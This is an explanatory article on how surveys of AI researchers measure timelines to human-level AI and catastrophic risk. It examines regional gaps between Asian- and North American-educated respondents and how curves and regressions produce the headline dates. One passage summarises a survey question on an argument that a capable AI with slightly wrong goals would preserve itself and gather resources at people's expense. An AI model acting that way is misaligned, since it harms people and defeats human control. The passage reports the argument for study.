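# Survey Evidence on Chinese AI Researchers' Timelines and Catastrophic Risk Judgments

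## What the surveys ask and how answers become dates

Surveys of artificial intelligence researchers usually ask when machines will be able to do everything that people can do, and how likely such machines are to cause a catastrophe. In a large international survey in 2016, more of the respondents had been educated in China than in any other country except the United States. It is still hard to establish what Chinese researchers expect, because the main results contradict each other.

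Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported on a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave even odds of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Zeng and Sun, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, circulated a questionnaire in China in 2021 and described their respondents' dates as "somewhat delayed" compared with those from surveys abroad. The two teams asked about different kinds of AI, surveyed different groups of people, and calculated dates from the answers in different ways.

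### Definitions and their strictness

The 2016 survey was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the four rounds together are the AI Impacts surveys. They focus on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that does all office work but cannot wire a house would not qualify, nor would a robot surgeon that outperforms human surgeons at ten times the cost. In the later rounds, respondents were instructed to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Respondents also had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so their dates don't account for events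 such as a war that halts research.

The definition grew out of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a lower bar, since the later definition requires machines to surpass humans at all tasks. Grace and colleagues noted in the 2016 paper that looser definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

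Some respondents were instead asked when labor would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers. In the 2023 round the even-odds year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although HLMI should bring full automation or something very close to it, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They note that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed, and that respondents date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one before they reach the full automation question. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek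 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results.

Articles cite the earlier date, for HLMI, more often than the later one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both.

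Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, a term they use for both artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, and superintelligence. They define the first as a system that adapts to challenges in its environment and can complete every task that humans can, and the second as one that surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence. The human-level half of this definition is looser than HLMI on performance and cost, since it requires only parity with humans and does not mention cost. It may be stricter in another respect, because it requires human-level intelligence "in all aspects", and some respondents who doubted that strong AI was possible cited the absence of consciousness or emotion in machines. HLMI has no such requirement. Including superintelligence adds a further ambiguity, because a respondent who took strong AI to have arrived with the first human-level system would give an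 earlier date than one who was waiting for both.

An existential risk is a risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording AI Impacts gives its respondents. Zeng and Sun's report sets out six agreed concepts for their survey, but existential risk is not one of them, so their respondents probably used their own definitions. "Catastrophic" usually has a much lower threshold. A study by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harms, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A financial crisis could meet that threshold without threatening the species.

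### How the AI Impacts surveys produce a year

Each respondent to an AI Impacts survey enters three numbers. Analysts use these numbers to produce a curve, which respondents never see, and take the headline year from it.

Each respondent gives three numbers, which yield three pairs of a probability and a year. Half of the respondents answer fixed-probabilities questions, giving the number of years until the chance of HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answer fixed-years questions, giving the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats are about the same belief, but fixed-years questions consistently produce later forecasts. The analysts then discard any set of answers in which the probability falls as time passes. If someone typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, they convert it. In the 2023 round they entered "never" as 100 million years.

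Next, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, which is defined over positive numbers and has two parameters, shape and scale. They choose the parameters that minimize the sum of squared gaps, (p1 − F(t1))² + (p2 − F(t2))² + (p3 − F(t3))², where F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years. A curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through all three points, so some fits distort what the person wrote. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, but when he replaced them with curves that matched every point exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

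The analysts then average the curves by taking the simple mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast, and the date newspapers quote is the year in which it crosses 50%.

To illustrate the averaging, suppose the forecasts of researchers A, B and C each follow an exponential curve, the simplest member of the gamma family. The curve is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years at which that researcher's probability reaches 50%. For A, m is 10 years, for B 20 and for C 150.

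| Years from now | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 5% | 28% |
| 25 | 82% | 58% | 11% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 21% | 67% |
| 150 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The mean probability crosses 50% at about 25 years. This aggregate year differs from both the median (20) and the mean (60) of the three personal dates. If C's date changes from 150 years to "never", the mean of the dates becomes meaningless, but the aggregate year moves only to 29, because C's probability was already low and cannot fall below zero. This stability is the main attraction of averaging probabilities rather than years. In the 2023 data, the median answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was 50 years, while the mean, with the "never" responses included, was about 457,000 years.

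The aggregate year is less stable when a respondent switches between an early date and a distant one. If A had the same curve as C, the three personal dates would be 20, 150 and 150, and the aggregate year would jump from 25 to about 74. (The match with the 2016 North American figure is a coincidence.) Changing one person's curve shifts the result by about half a century because the aggregate curve is nearly flat where it now crosses 50%. A large gap between two regions can therefore arise because one has more people with very distant dates, and doesn't necessarily mean that its typical researcher is decades more skeptical.

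Adamczewski considered using each year's median probability instead of the mean. In the invented example, the median is always B's answer, so the even-odds date is 20 years, and the curve reaches 80% after 46 years instead of 117. He did not think either method was clearly right, but he objected to reducing the forecast to one year. The 2023 results support his objection, since the mean curve for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110. When he pooled the HLMI and full automation answers and used medians, the three dates became 2048, 2073 and 2103. Individual answers varied even more. Asked in effect about 2048, the middle half of researchers gave chances from 1% to 60%. The narrow confidence band on the published charts measures how precisely the analysts know the average, not how much researchers agree.

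Zeng and Sun asked respondents to choose a date from a list, then added up the percentage who had chosen each date or an earlier one. That total is a share of people, whereas the AI Impacts curve is an average of probabilities. Suppose the same three researchers, A, B and C, each had to pick one date and picked their even-odds year. The total would reach half of the group at 20 years and all of it at 150, but their averaged curves do not reach 90% until about 260 years. Zeng and Sun based their comparison with foreign surveys on the point where their total reached about 90%, and at that point the choice of method alone can move a date by a century.

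### Four ways to ask about risk

AI Impacts asks respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause extinction or comparable disempowerment. The wording varies between random groups. One version specifies a human failure to control the systems, and another sets a limit of 100 years. A separate question has respondents divide 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The mean probability and the share of respondents above a threshold are both fair summaries of the answers to the first question, but they are easy to confuse. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round the mean across the three versions was 18.2%, and 51% of researchers gave a chance of 10% or more.

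Zeng and Sun asked a yes-or-no question, whether strong AI poses an existential risk, and about two thirds of respondents answered yes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably answer yes because a 2% risk is still a risk, or no because the outcome is unlikely. The share of yes answers therefore cannot be converted into a probability, and it should not be compared with a median estimate of 5% or 10%, which measures something different.

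Other surveys ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. In a 2022 survey of researchers who publish on computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, according to Grace and colleagues' review of earlier work. Respondents could agree that such a catastrophe was plausible without thinking it likely. Their answers can also reflect response style, a habit such as agreeing or choosing the midpoint regardless of the question's content. AI Impacts uses a related format, a scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern" for eleven scenarios, and its analysts concede that they cannot tell whether a respondent found a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

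Ranking questions make respondents choose between risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 experts in the MIT FutureTech study had to name their top three concerns out of 24, and that weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. A ranking shows which risks worry a group most but not how much, since people who think every risk is negligible can still produce a clear top choice.

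### Who counts as a Chinese AI researcher

The phrase "Chinese AI researchers" covers at least four populations, which overlap only in part.

Evidence on Chinese AI researchers can refer to four groups. The first is people educated in China. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used the region of a respondent's undergraduate degree as a proxy for country of origin, but cautioned that many of their Asian respondents now studied or worked outside Asia. The second is people working in China, who have different colleagues, employers and public debate around them. The third is Chinese nationals abroad, who are counted by undergraduate region only if they left after university. The fourth is all Asian-educated researchers, the group behind the best-known regional results. The 2016 HLMI figures included 68 of them, of whom 36 had studied in China and 20 in India. The 2023 figures included 624,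 but the published regional curves for that round do not separate China from the rest of Asia.

A researcher can fit one of these labels and not another. A graduate of a Beijing university who now works in California is Chinese-educated and Asian-educated but does not work in China. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from Toronto who then joined a Shanghai laboratory works in China but falls under North America in the AI Impacts data. An Indian graduate in Bangalore counts toward the Asian forecast but has no connection with China.

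Zeng and Sun's "Chinese participants" do not fit neatly into any of these populations. Zeng and Sun released the questionnaire publicly and shared it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and most respondents were neither AI scholars nor AI developers. They relied largely on a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and whose chance of being selected from the population is unknown. AI Impacts draws its invitations from a list of published authors, so it knows whom it asked, but not everyone replies. Its results are therefore at risk of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who do not.

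## The 2016 survey that found a 44-year gap

The 44-year gap comes from a survey with 352 respondents. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran it in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They did not ask about nationality, but found the regional difference by looking up where respondents had studied.

### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 editions of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The team worried that people with strong views would be more likely to answer, so they left the subject out of the invitation and kept the survey to about 12 minutes. They also paid $250 to every tenth person who finished, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire (ESPAI stands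 for Expert Survey on Progress in AI).

Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. Most were asked about HLMI, while others were asked a set of questions about jobs that ended with the full automation of labor. Both sets are labeled "1 of 7" in the printout, so they were alternatives, and the HLMI dates and the job dates come from different people. The regional chart for HLMI covers 211 respondents.

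A third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI might arrive, and 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

In the questionnaire, the researchers asked respondents about their research area and whether they worked in industry or academia, but not where they were born, had studied or lived, so no respondents identified themselves as Asian or Chinese. The researchers took the region of each respondent's first degree from public sources such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar profiles, and could not find it for about 8% of respondents. The published analysis does not use the country where respondents were working in 2016, so it cannot separate researchers in China from graduates of Chinese universities working abroad.

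### Dates by region and country

Respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The regional and national 50% dates fall well before or after that year.

| First degree in | Respondents | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 28 | 2044 |
| Asia, including China | 68 | 30 | 2046 |
| North America, including the United States | 64 | 74 | 2090 |
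| United States | 53 | 76 | 2092 |

The gap between China and the United States is 48 years, slightly wider than the gap between Asia and North America. It does not independently confirm the regional result, because the two comparisons include mostly the same people. Chinese graduates made up just over half of the Asian group, and American graduates made up 53 of the 64 North Americans.

The dates also show that Chinese graduates did not differ much from other Asian graduates. The Asian curve is an average over all 68 people, so if the 36 Chinese graduates reached 50% at 28 years and the whole group at 30, the other 32 must have reached it after 30 years, though probably only a few years later.

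Grace and colleagues give no margin of error for the national dates in their text, and the Chinese average comes from only 36 people. Each person accounts for 2.8 percentage points of that average, so one who switched from near certainty to "never" would lower the curve by almost that much.

In these data, experts' forecasts differed far more by where they had studied than by their branch of the field. Toby Walsh asked a nearly identical question in a 2017 survey and got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, compared with 2057 from the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Grace and colleagues called that difference tiny next to the one between Asians and North Americans.

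Respondents seem not to have known how far apart they were. In the blog post *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) reported that more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Later opinion moved toward the date given by the Asian-educated group in 2016. The whole 2023 sample gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2047, one year after that group's date.

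### What the regression adds

Other differences between the groups could have explained the gap. Asian-educated respondents might have been younger or less cited, and their age or standing might have led them to predict earlier dates. More of them might also have received the fixed-probabilities version of the question, which produces earlier dates. Grace and colleagues checked these possibilities with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay fixed.

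For each respondent, the survey team took the logarithm of the number of years until that person's probability curve reached 50%. On a logarithmic scale, 20 years is as far from 40 as 100 is from 200, which suits forecasts that range from a few years to many centuries. The team then related this number to gender, citations, seniority (years since the start of the PhD), question version and region of first degree, with Asia as the baseline region. They used a robust method, which gives less weight to people whose answers lie far from everyone else's.

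The coefficient for North America was 1.05 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a ratio of *e*^1.05, or about 2.9. North American graduates therefore gave dates about 2.9 times as far away as Asian graduates who were alike in the other respects. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, was 0.21. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the coefficient runs from 0.64 to 1.46, or from 1.9 to 4.3 times. If the typical Asian graduate said 20 years, the typical North American graduate would have said about 57, with a range of 38 to 86.

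The other coefficients convert in the same way.

| Factor | Coefficient | Dates multiplied by | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in North America, not Asia | 1.05 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| First degree in Europe, not Asia | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| First degree in the Middle East, not Asia | −0.23 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Fixed-probabilities question | −0.34 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
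| More citations | −0.10 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| More seniority | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.4 |

These ratios assume that region and question version entered the calculation as plain yes-or-no variables. Grace and colleagues write that they "standardized inputs", meaning they put them on a common scale, but they do not say whether this included the yes-or-no variables.

Citations and seniority did not predict timelines. Both ranges include 1, the value for no effect. The survey is too small to show that either effect is exactly zero, but its results rule out one close to the size of the regional effect. The Asian group therefore did not give early dates simply because its members were more junior.

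A few very distant dates can shift the aggregate year considerably, so a handful of extreme North American skeptics might have produced the gap between 30 and 74 years. The regression limits the influence of such answers by using each person's own date, on a scale that shrinks extreme values, with a method that discounts outliers. It still gives a ratio of 2.9, compared with about 2.5 for the two aggregate dates. North American graduates in general gave later dates, so the gap does not depend on a few of them.

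Chance is also a poor explanation. The North American coefficient is five times its standard error, which would be very unlikely if there were no regional difference among the kinds of people who replied. The people who ignored the invitation might still have answered differently, although their regional mix was similar to that of the respondents.

European graduates gave dates between those of Asian and North American graduates, and the few graduates from the Middle East gave dates about as early as the Asian ones. It would therefore be as reasonable to say that North Americans expected HLMI unusually late as that Asians expected it unusually early.

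The regression leaves out several things that might explain the difference, including current country and respondents' answers about their research area, their employer and how much they had thought about HLMI. For example, if Asian graduates were more likely to work in a subfield that was advancing quickly in 2016, the regional coefficient would include that effect. The published table also has no separate coefficient for China, so the estimate of 2.9 applies to Asian graduates as a whole.

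### Forecasts for particular jobs

The respondents who skipped the HLMI question estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated dates for it and then for the full automation of labor. The table below shows the forecast number of years from 2016 until each event reached a 50% chance, with HLMI added for comparison.

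| Event | Asia | North America | Europe | North America minus Asia | North America divided by Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 80.0 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 168.6 | 130.8 | 64.4 | 1.6 |
| HLMI (different respondents) | 30 | 74 | not stated | 44 | 2.5 |

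Asian graduates gave an earlier date than North Americans in every row, as Grace and colleagues point out, but the gap varies widely. For truck driving it is about five months, and both groups' dates fall in 2026. The North American date is twice as far away for retail work, about a third further away for surgeons, and only 13% further away for AI researchers.

General optimism should have shortened all the dates in roughly the same proportion, but it didn't. The groups agreed about truck driving, which developers were already trying to automate on public roads, and disagreed most, in years, about the most remote and abstract event. European graduates complicate the comparison further because they gave the latest dates of the three groups for truck drivers and surgeons but the earliest, by 29 years, for AI researchers.

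The job forecasts come from fewer people than the HLMI forecasts. At most 141 people across all regions answered the job questions (the 352 who replied minus 211). Grace and colleagues give no regional counts for this table, but if the regional mix matched that of the whole sample, about 40 of the 141 had studied in Asia. A ten-year difference between groups of that size may be partly noise.

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. Asian graduates gave HLMI 30 years and full automation of labor 104, a gap of 74 years. North American graduates put the two events almost 95 years apart. Both gaps are larger than those between the regions, which are 44 years for HLMI and 64 for full automation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives fuller results than the article, calls the difference between the two questions a large framing effect, meaning that answers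 changed with how the question was put.

The effect is large enough to reverse the regional result. If one team had asked Asian graduates about full automation and another had asked North American graduates about HLMI, the Asian graduates' date would have been 104 years away and the North Americans' 74. A reader who took the two questions as equivalent would have concluded that Asian researchers were more skeptical. Comparing surveys from different countries that define advanced AI differently carries this risk.

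The Asian column also has a contradiction. In it, full automation is 104.2 years away and the automation of AI researchers is 109.0 years away, although full automation includes AI researchers. Averaging alone cannot cause this, because if every respondent had put full automation at least as far away as the automation of AI researchers, the averages would have kept that order. Either some respondents gave inconsistent answers, the fitted curves distorted their answers, or a few respondents answered only one of the two questions.

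Asian graduates were not the only ones to give inconsistent answers. In the plain medians for the whole sample, the occupation that respondents had picked as one of the last to be automated had a 50% chance of being automated within 100 years, while full automation had a 50% chance within 90. Inconsistencies like these suggest that many respondents did not hold firm views about dates a century away. The 64-year regional gap for full automation therefore deserves less weight than the HLMI gap, which concerns nearer dates and is supported by a regression.

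The researchers also asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, but they published the forecast dates only for the whole sample.

### Risk answers for the whole sample only

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). They add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately, so they need not match any one person's answers.

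Other questions measured concern about AI safety. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals would pursue them at people's expense, and would try to preserve itself and acquire resources to do so. Of those who answered, 70% considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. When asked about research to reduce the risks of AI in general, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and 12% wanted less.

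Grace and colleagues do not break down any of these answers by region or country. The 5% median is therefore not evidence of what Chinese graduates in particular thought, since their answers could have been much higher or much lower without changing it much.

The early dates that respondents from China gave for HLMI do not show how likely they thought a bad outcome was. The question about outcomes told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so the answers measure how badly they expected things to go once it arrived, regardless of when. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2044 and one who expected it in 2092 could both have answered 5%. Researchers who expected HLMI early might have been more worried because there would be less time to prepare, or they might have been more confident in the technology generally. The published article has no data showing which was more common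 among the respondents from China.

### How "studied in Asia" became "Asian"

Grace and colleagues put their caveat about using first degrees as a proxy for origin in the last sentence of their passage on the regional result. The passage is headed "Asians Expect HLMI 44 Years Before North Americans". The abstract refers only to "Asian respondents", so someone who read the abstract alone could not have known that the category came from university records found online.

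Grace's own wording was more exact. In her June 2017 blog post, she compared "researchers who studied in Asia" with those who had studied in North America. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote years later to answer criticism of the surveys, she again referred to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia.

The shorter wording reached more people. The researchers released the article as a preprint in May 2017, more than a year before its journal publication, and according to the FAQ it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets, including the BBC, and says coverage commonly emphasized the difference between "Asian and North American estimates". It doesn't mention undergraduate degrees either. In *Do AI Experts Exist?* (2017), the blogger Peter quoted the full sentence from the abstract, including its mention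 of Asian respondents, without the caveat, and called the results "bizarre".

He found it bizarre that 75 years would pass between AI that outperforms humans at all tasks and AI that automates all jobs. He wondered whether some occupations consist mostly of having status, which a machine could not take over. The researchers had tried to exclude that possibility by telling respondents to ignore the advantages of being human, though respondents may not have done so.

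Coverage also blurred the difference between what machines could do and what employers would use them for. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) told its readers not to expect a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027, or human hands performing delicate surgery by 2053. But the instruction to respondents in the AI Impacts printout was "Think feasibility, not adoption", and those were only the years when the forecast chance reached 50%. A reader who learned of the regional gap from coverage like this might have wrongly concluded that Asian researchers expected mass unemployment within 30 years.

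Most outlets described the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome as low, according to the AI Impacts list, and the *Daily Mail* took it as relatively good news. Grace thought it remarkable that scientists would give such odds to their own field leading to an outcome near human extinction, though she acknowledged that people might be misusing small probabilities.

*MIT Technology Review* suggested that 40 years is a suspicious answer because the person giving it will have retired by about then and won't be around to blame. AI Impacts replied that it had found no evidence for this. If the theory were right, junior researchers should have given later dates than senior ones, because they have more of their careers ahead of them. In a regression on the survey data, senior researchers gave slightly later dates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

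## Repeat surveys from 2019 to 2024

Researchers asked about HLMI, or something close to it, in four more surveys between 2019 and 2024. In the 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia again gave earlier dates than those with a first degree from North America. The gap in years had probably shrunk by 2023, though its size is uncertain from the published figures. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports results for all regions together.

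### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey run mostly in September and October 2019. It closely followed the design of the 2016 survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also worked on. The team wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2018. They received 524 replies, of which 289 contained a usable forecast for human-level AI.

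Newly contacted researchers, however, gave dates for a different target, "human-level machine intelligence", which would exist once machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This is easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because machines can fall short on almost a tenth of tasks and don't have to be cheaper than people. The new question also dropped the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

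The team also calculated the group's date differently. Like AI Impacts, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but they then took the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter and drew a single curve from those two numbers. Outliers affect this result less than they affect an average of probabilities. This method gave a 50% date of 2060. The 2016 answers, recalculated the same way, gave 2058 instead of 2061, so the easier target had not produced an earlier date.

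To compare regions, Zhang and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% date, with North American graduates as the baseline. The coefficient for Asia was −0.472 (standard error 0.229), which means North American graduates gave dates about 1.6 times as far away as Asian graduates did, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.5. The ratio in 2016 was 2.9.

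The article overstates the difference when it describes Asian graduates' timelines as "49% shorter". A coefficient of −0.472 on a logarithmic scale means timelines about 38% shorter. The 49% probably comes from reading a coefficient of −0.495, from a fuller version of the model, as a percentage, which is roughly accurate only for coefficients close to zero. The article is also inconsistent about the fuller model, which adds citations, workplace, familiarity with AI safety and question version. According to the text, only question version was a significant predictor, but the table also marks the Asian coefficient as significant.

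The regional result is also fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if no real one existed, is about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues tested many other factors alongside region, and testing more factors makes it more likely that some will pass the limit by luck. Holm's correction accounts for this by lowering the limit for the strongest result as the number of tests grows. With the seven factors in the simplest model, the limit would be about 0.007. Zhang and colleagues write that none of their results remains significant after the correction, and they ask anyone who cites the results to say so.

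Taken alone, the 2019 survey is modest support for a gap in the same direction as in 2016. The gap did not pass the correction for seven comparisons, but this is not evidence that it had disappeared. The effect of the question version also failed the correction, although it appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023 too. A reader who already knew about the 2016 gap would have had only one comparison to check, for which a p-value of 0.04 is significant. The regions were in the same order in both years, with Asian graduates giving the earliest forecasts, Europeans in the middle and North Americans the latest, although the European coefficient in 2019 was well within the range of chance.

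The survey by Zhang and colleagues adds little about China specifically. They drew separate forecast curves for graduates of four countries, including 41 from China and 59 from the United States, but their regression has no coefficient for China. Chinese graduates made up 44% of the 94 Asian graduates who gave a forecast.

Most people in the 2019 survey's Asian group worked outside Asia. Among all respondents, 39% had taken their first degree in Asia but only 12% worked there, so at least two thirds of the Asian graduates must have been working elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also warn, citing an earlier study, that the country of a first degree gives the wrong nationality for up to 20% of people.

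### The 49 people who answered twice

Two surveys of different people cannot show whether individuals changed their minds, so Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had taken part in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to a forecast from the first survey. These 49 people answered the original HLMI question, with the strict definition.

The group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062, 46 years after the 2016 survey, to 2076, 57 years after the 2019 survey. The change wasn't statistically significant, and it depended on how the team had asked the question. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The 27 who gave years for fixed probabilities hardly changed their forecasts overall. Their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which is a slightly earlier date.

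This group cannot show whether the regional gap lasted. Asian graduates were 14% of the people who replied a second time, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Chinese graduates were 8% of those who replied again. If the 49 had the same mix, about seven had studied in Asia, including about four in China. The shortage of Asian graduates may partly explain why the 49 gave a slightly later date in 2016 than the full sample, 2062 compared with 2058.

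### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

AI Impacts asked the strict HLMI question again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Grace and colleagues published both rounds together in October 2025. For 2022 they invited a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 people responded. For 2023 they invited all the authors they could reach from those two conferences and four other venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*), and 2,778 responded. As in 2016, only some respondents saw the HLMI question, so the HLMI dates come from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

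Grace and colleagues write that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than those who had been in North America. As evidence they cite an appendix, which charts the 2023 forecasts by region of first degree.

| Region of first degree, 2023 | Respondents with an HLMI forecast |
|---|---|
| Asia | 624 |
| Europe | 499 |
| North America | 414 |
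| Other regions | 72 |

In the chart, Asia has the earliest forecasts. Grace and colleagues do not report the 50% date for each region, a significance test or 95% range for the difference between regions, or a chart for 2022. They did test whether the overall date had moved between 2022 and 2023, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers. Among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% range from 7.6 to 17.4.

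Grace and colleagues write, in an appendix on whether the respondents were typical, that Asian graduates in 2023 expected HLMI 11 years earlier than graduates of Europe, North America and other regions combined. It's unclear how many people this figure covers. The passage describes checks on a random sample of 369 respondents whose backgrounds the team looked up in public sources, but the chart by region covers 1,609 people. If the figure comes from the smaller sample, it may rest on little more than 200 forecasts, because many of the 369 would not have been asked the HLMI question.

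Grace and colleagues also charted the 2023 forecasts by time in the field and by number of citations, with a little over 200 people in each chart, and found no significant effect of either. The 2016 regression also showed no significant effect of seniority or citations, so where people studied stands out as the background factor in both years.

The surveys are not fully independent. All of them drew on authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers had taken an earlier round before answering a later one. An Asian-educated researcher who gave an early date in 2016 could have done so again in 2022 and 2023. The agreement between rounds is good evidence that the gap persists among researchers who publish at these conferences, but weaker evidence about Asian-educated researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all.

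Chinese graduates made up 53% of the Asian group in 2016 and 44% in 2019. A similar share in 2023 would mean roughly 270 to 330 Chinese graduates, several times as many as in either earlier survey, though the four added venues could have changed the mix. That would be enough for a fairly precise national estimate, but the article does not provide one.

### Whether the gap narrowed

The 44-year gap in 2016 is between Asian and North American graduates, while the 11-year gap in 2023 is between Asian graduates and everyone else. Subtracting one from the other would exaggerate the change, because the 2023 comparison group includes European graduates, who tended to give earlier dates than North Americans.

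The 2016 results allow a rough comparison on the same terms. The whole sample reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 45 years, and Asian graduates reached it after 30. Since the Asian average was already above 50% at 45 years, the average for everyone else must have been below 50% then, which puts the 2016 gap between the two groups at more than 15 years. The 2023 figure of 11 years suggests that the gap narrowed in years, provided that Grace and colleagues measured it between the two groups' 50% dates.

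The gap in years between two groups' forecasts can shrink even if their proportional disagreement stays the same. Suppose Asian graduates expect HLMI in 20 years and North American graduates in 40. If both groups halve their estimates, the gap falls from 20 years to 10, but the North Americans still expect to wait twice as long. The overall forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. If the regional forecasts had shrunk in the same proportion, the original 44-year gap would have become about 23 years.

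Ratios avoid this problem. In 2016, other respondents' wait until a 50% chance was more than 1.5 times as long as that of Asian graduates, and probably less than 2.5 times, the ratio for North Americans alone. The 2023 ratio has to be estimated from the overall wait of 24 years and the 11-year gap between the two groups. The overall wait must lie between the two groups' waits, so Asian graduates' wait was between 13 and 24 years, and other respondents' was 11 years longer. The ratio was therefore between about 1.5 and 1.8.

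| Survey | Asian graduates compared with | Asian graduates with a forecast | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | North American graduates | 68 | 44 | 2.5 (group dates), 2.9 (regression) |
| 2016 | Everyone else | 68 | More than 15 | More than 1.5 |
| 2019 | North American graduates | 94 | Not stated | 1.6 (regression) |
| 2022 | North American graduates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
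| 2023 | Everyone else | Up to 624 | 11 | About 1.5 to 1.8 |

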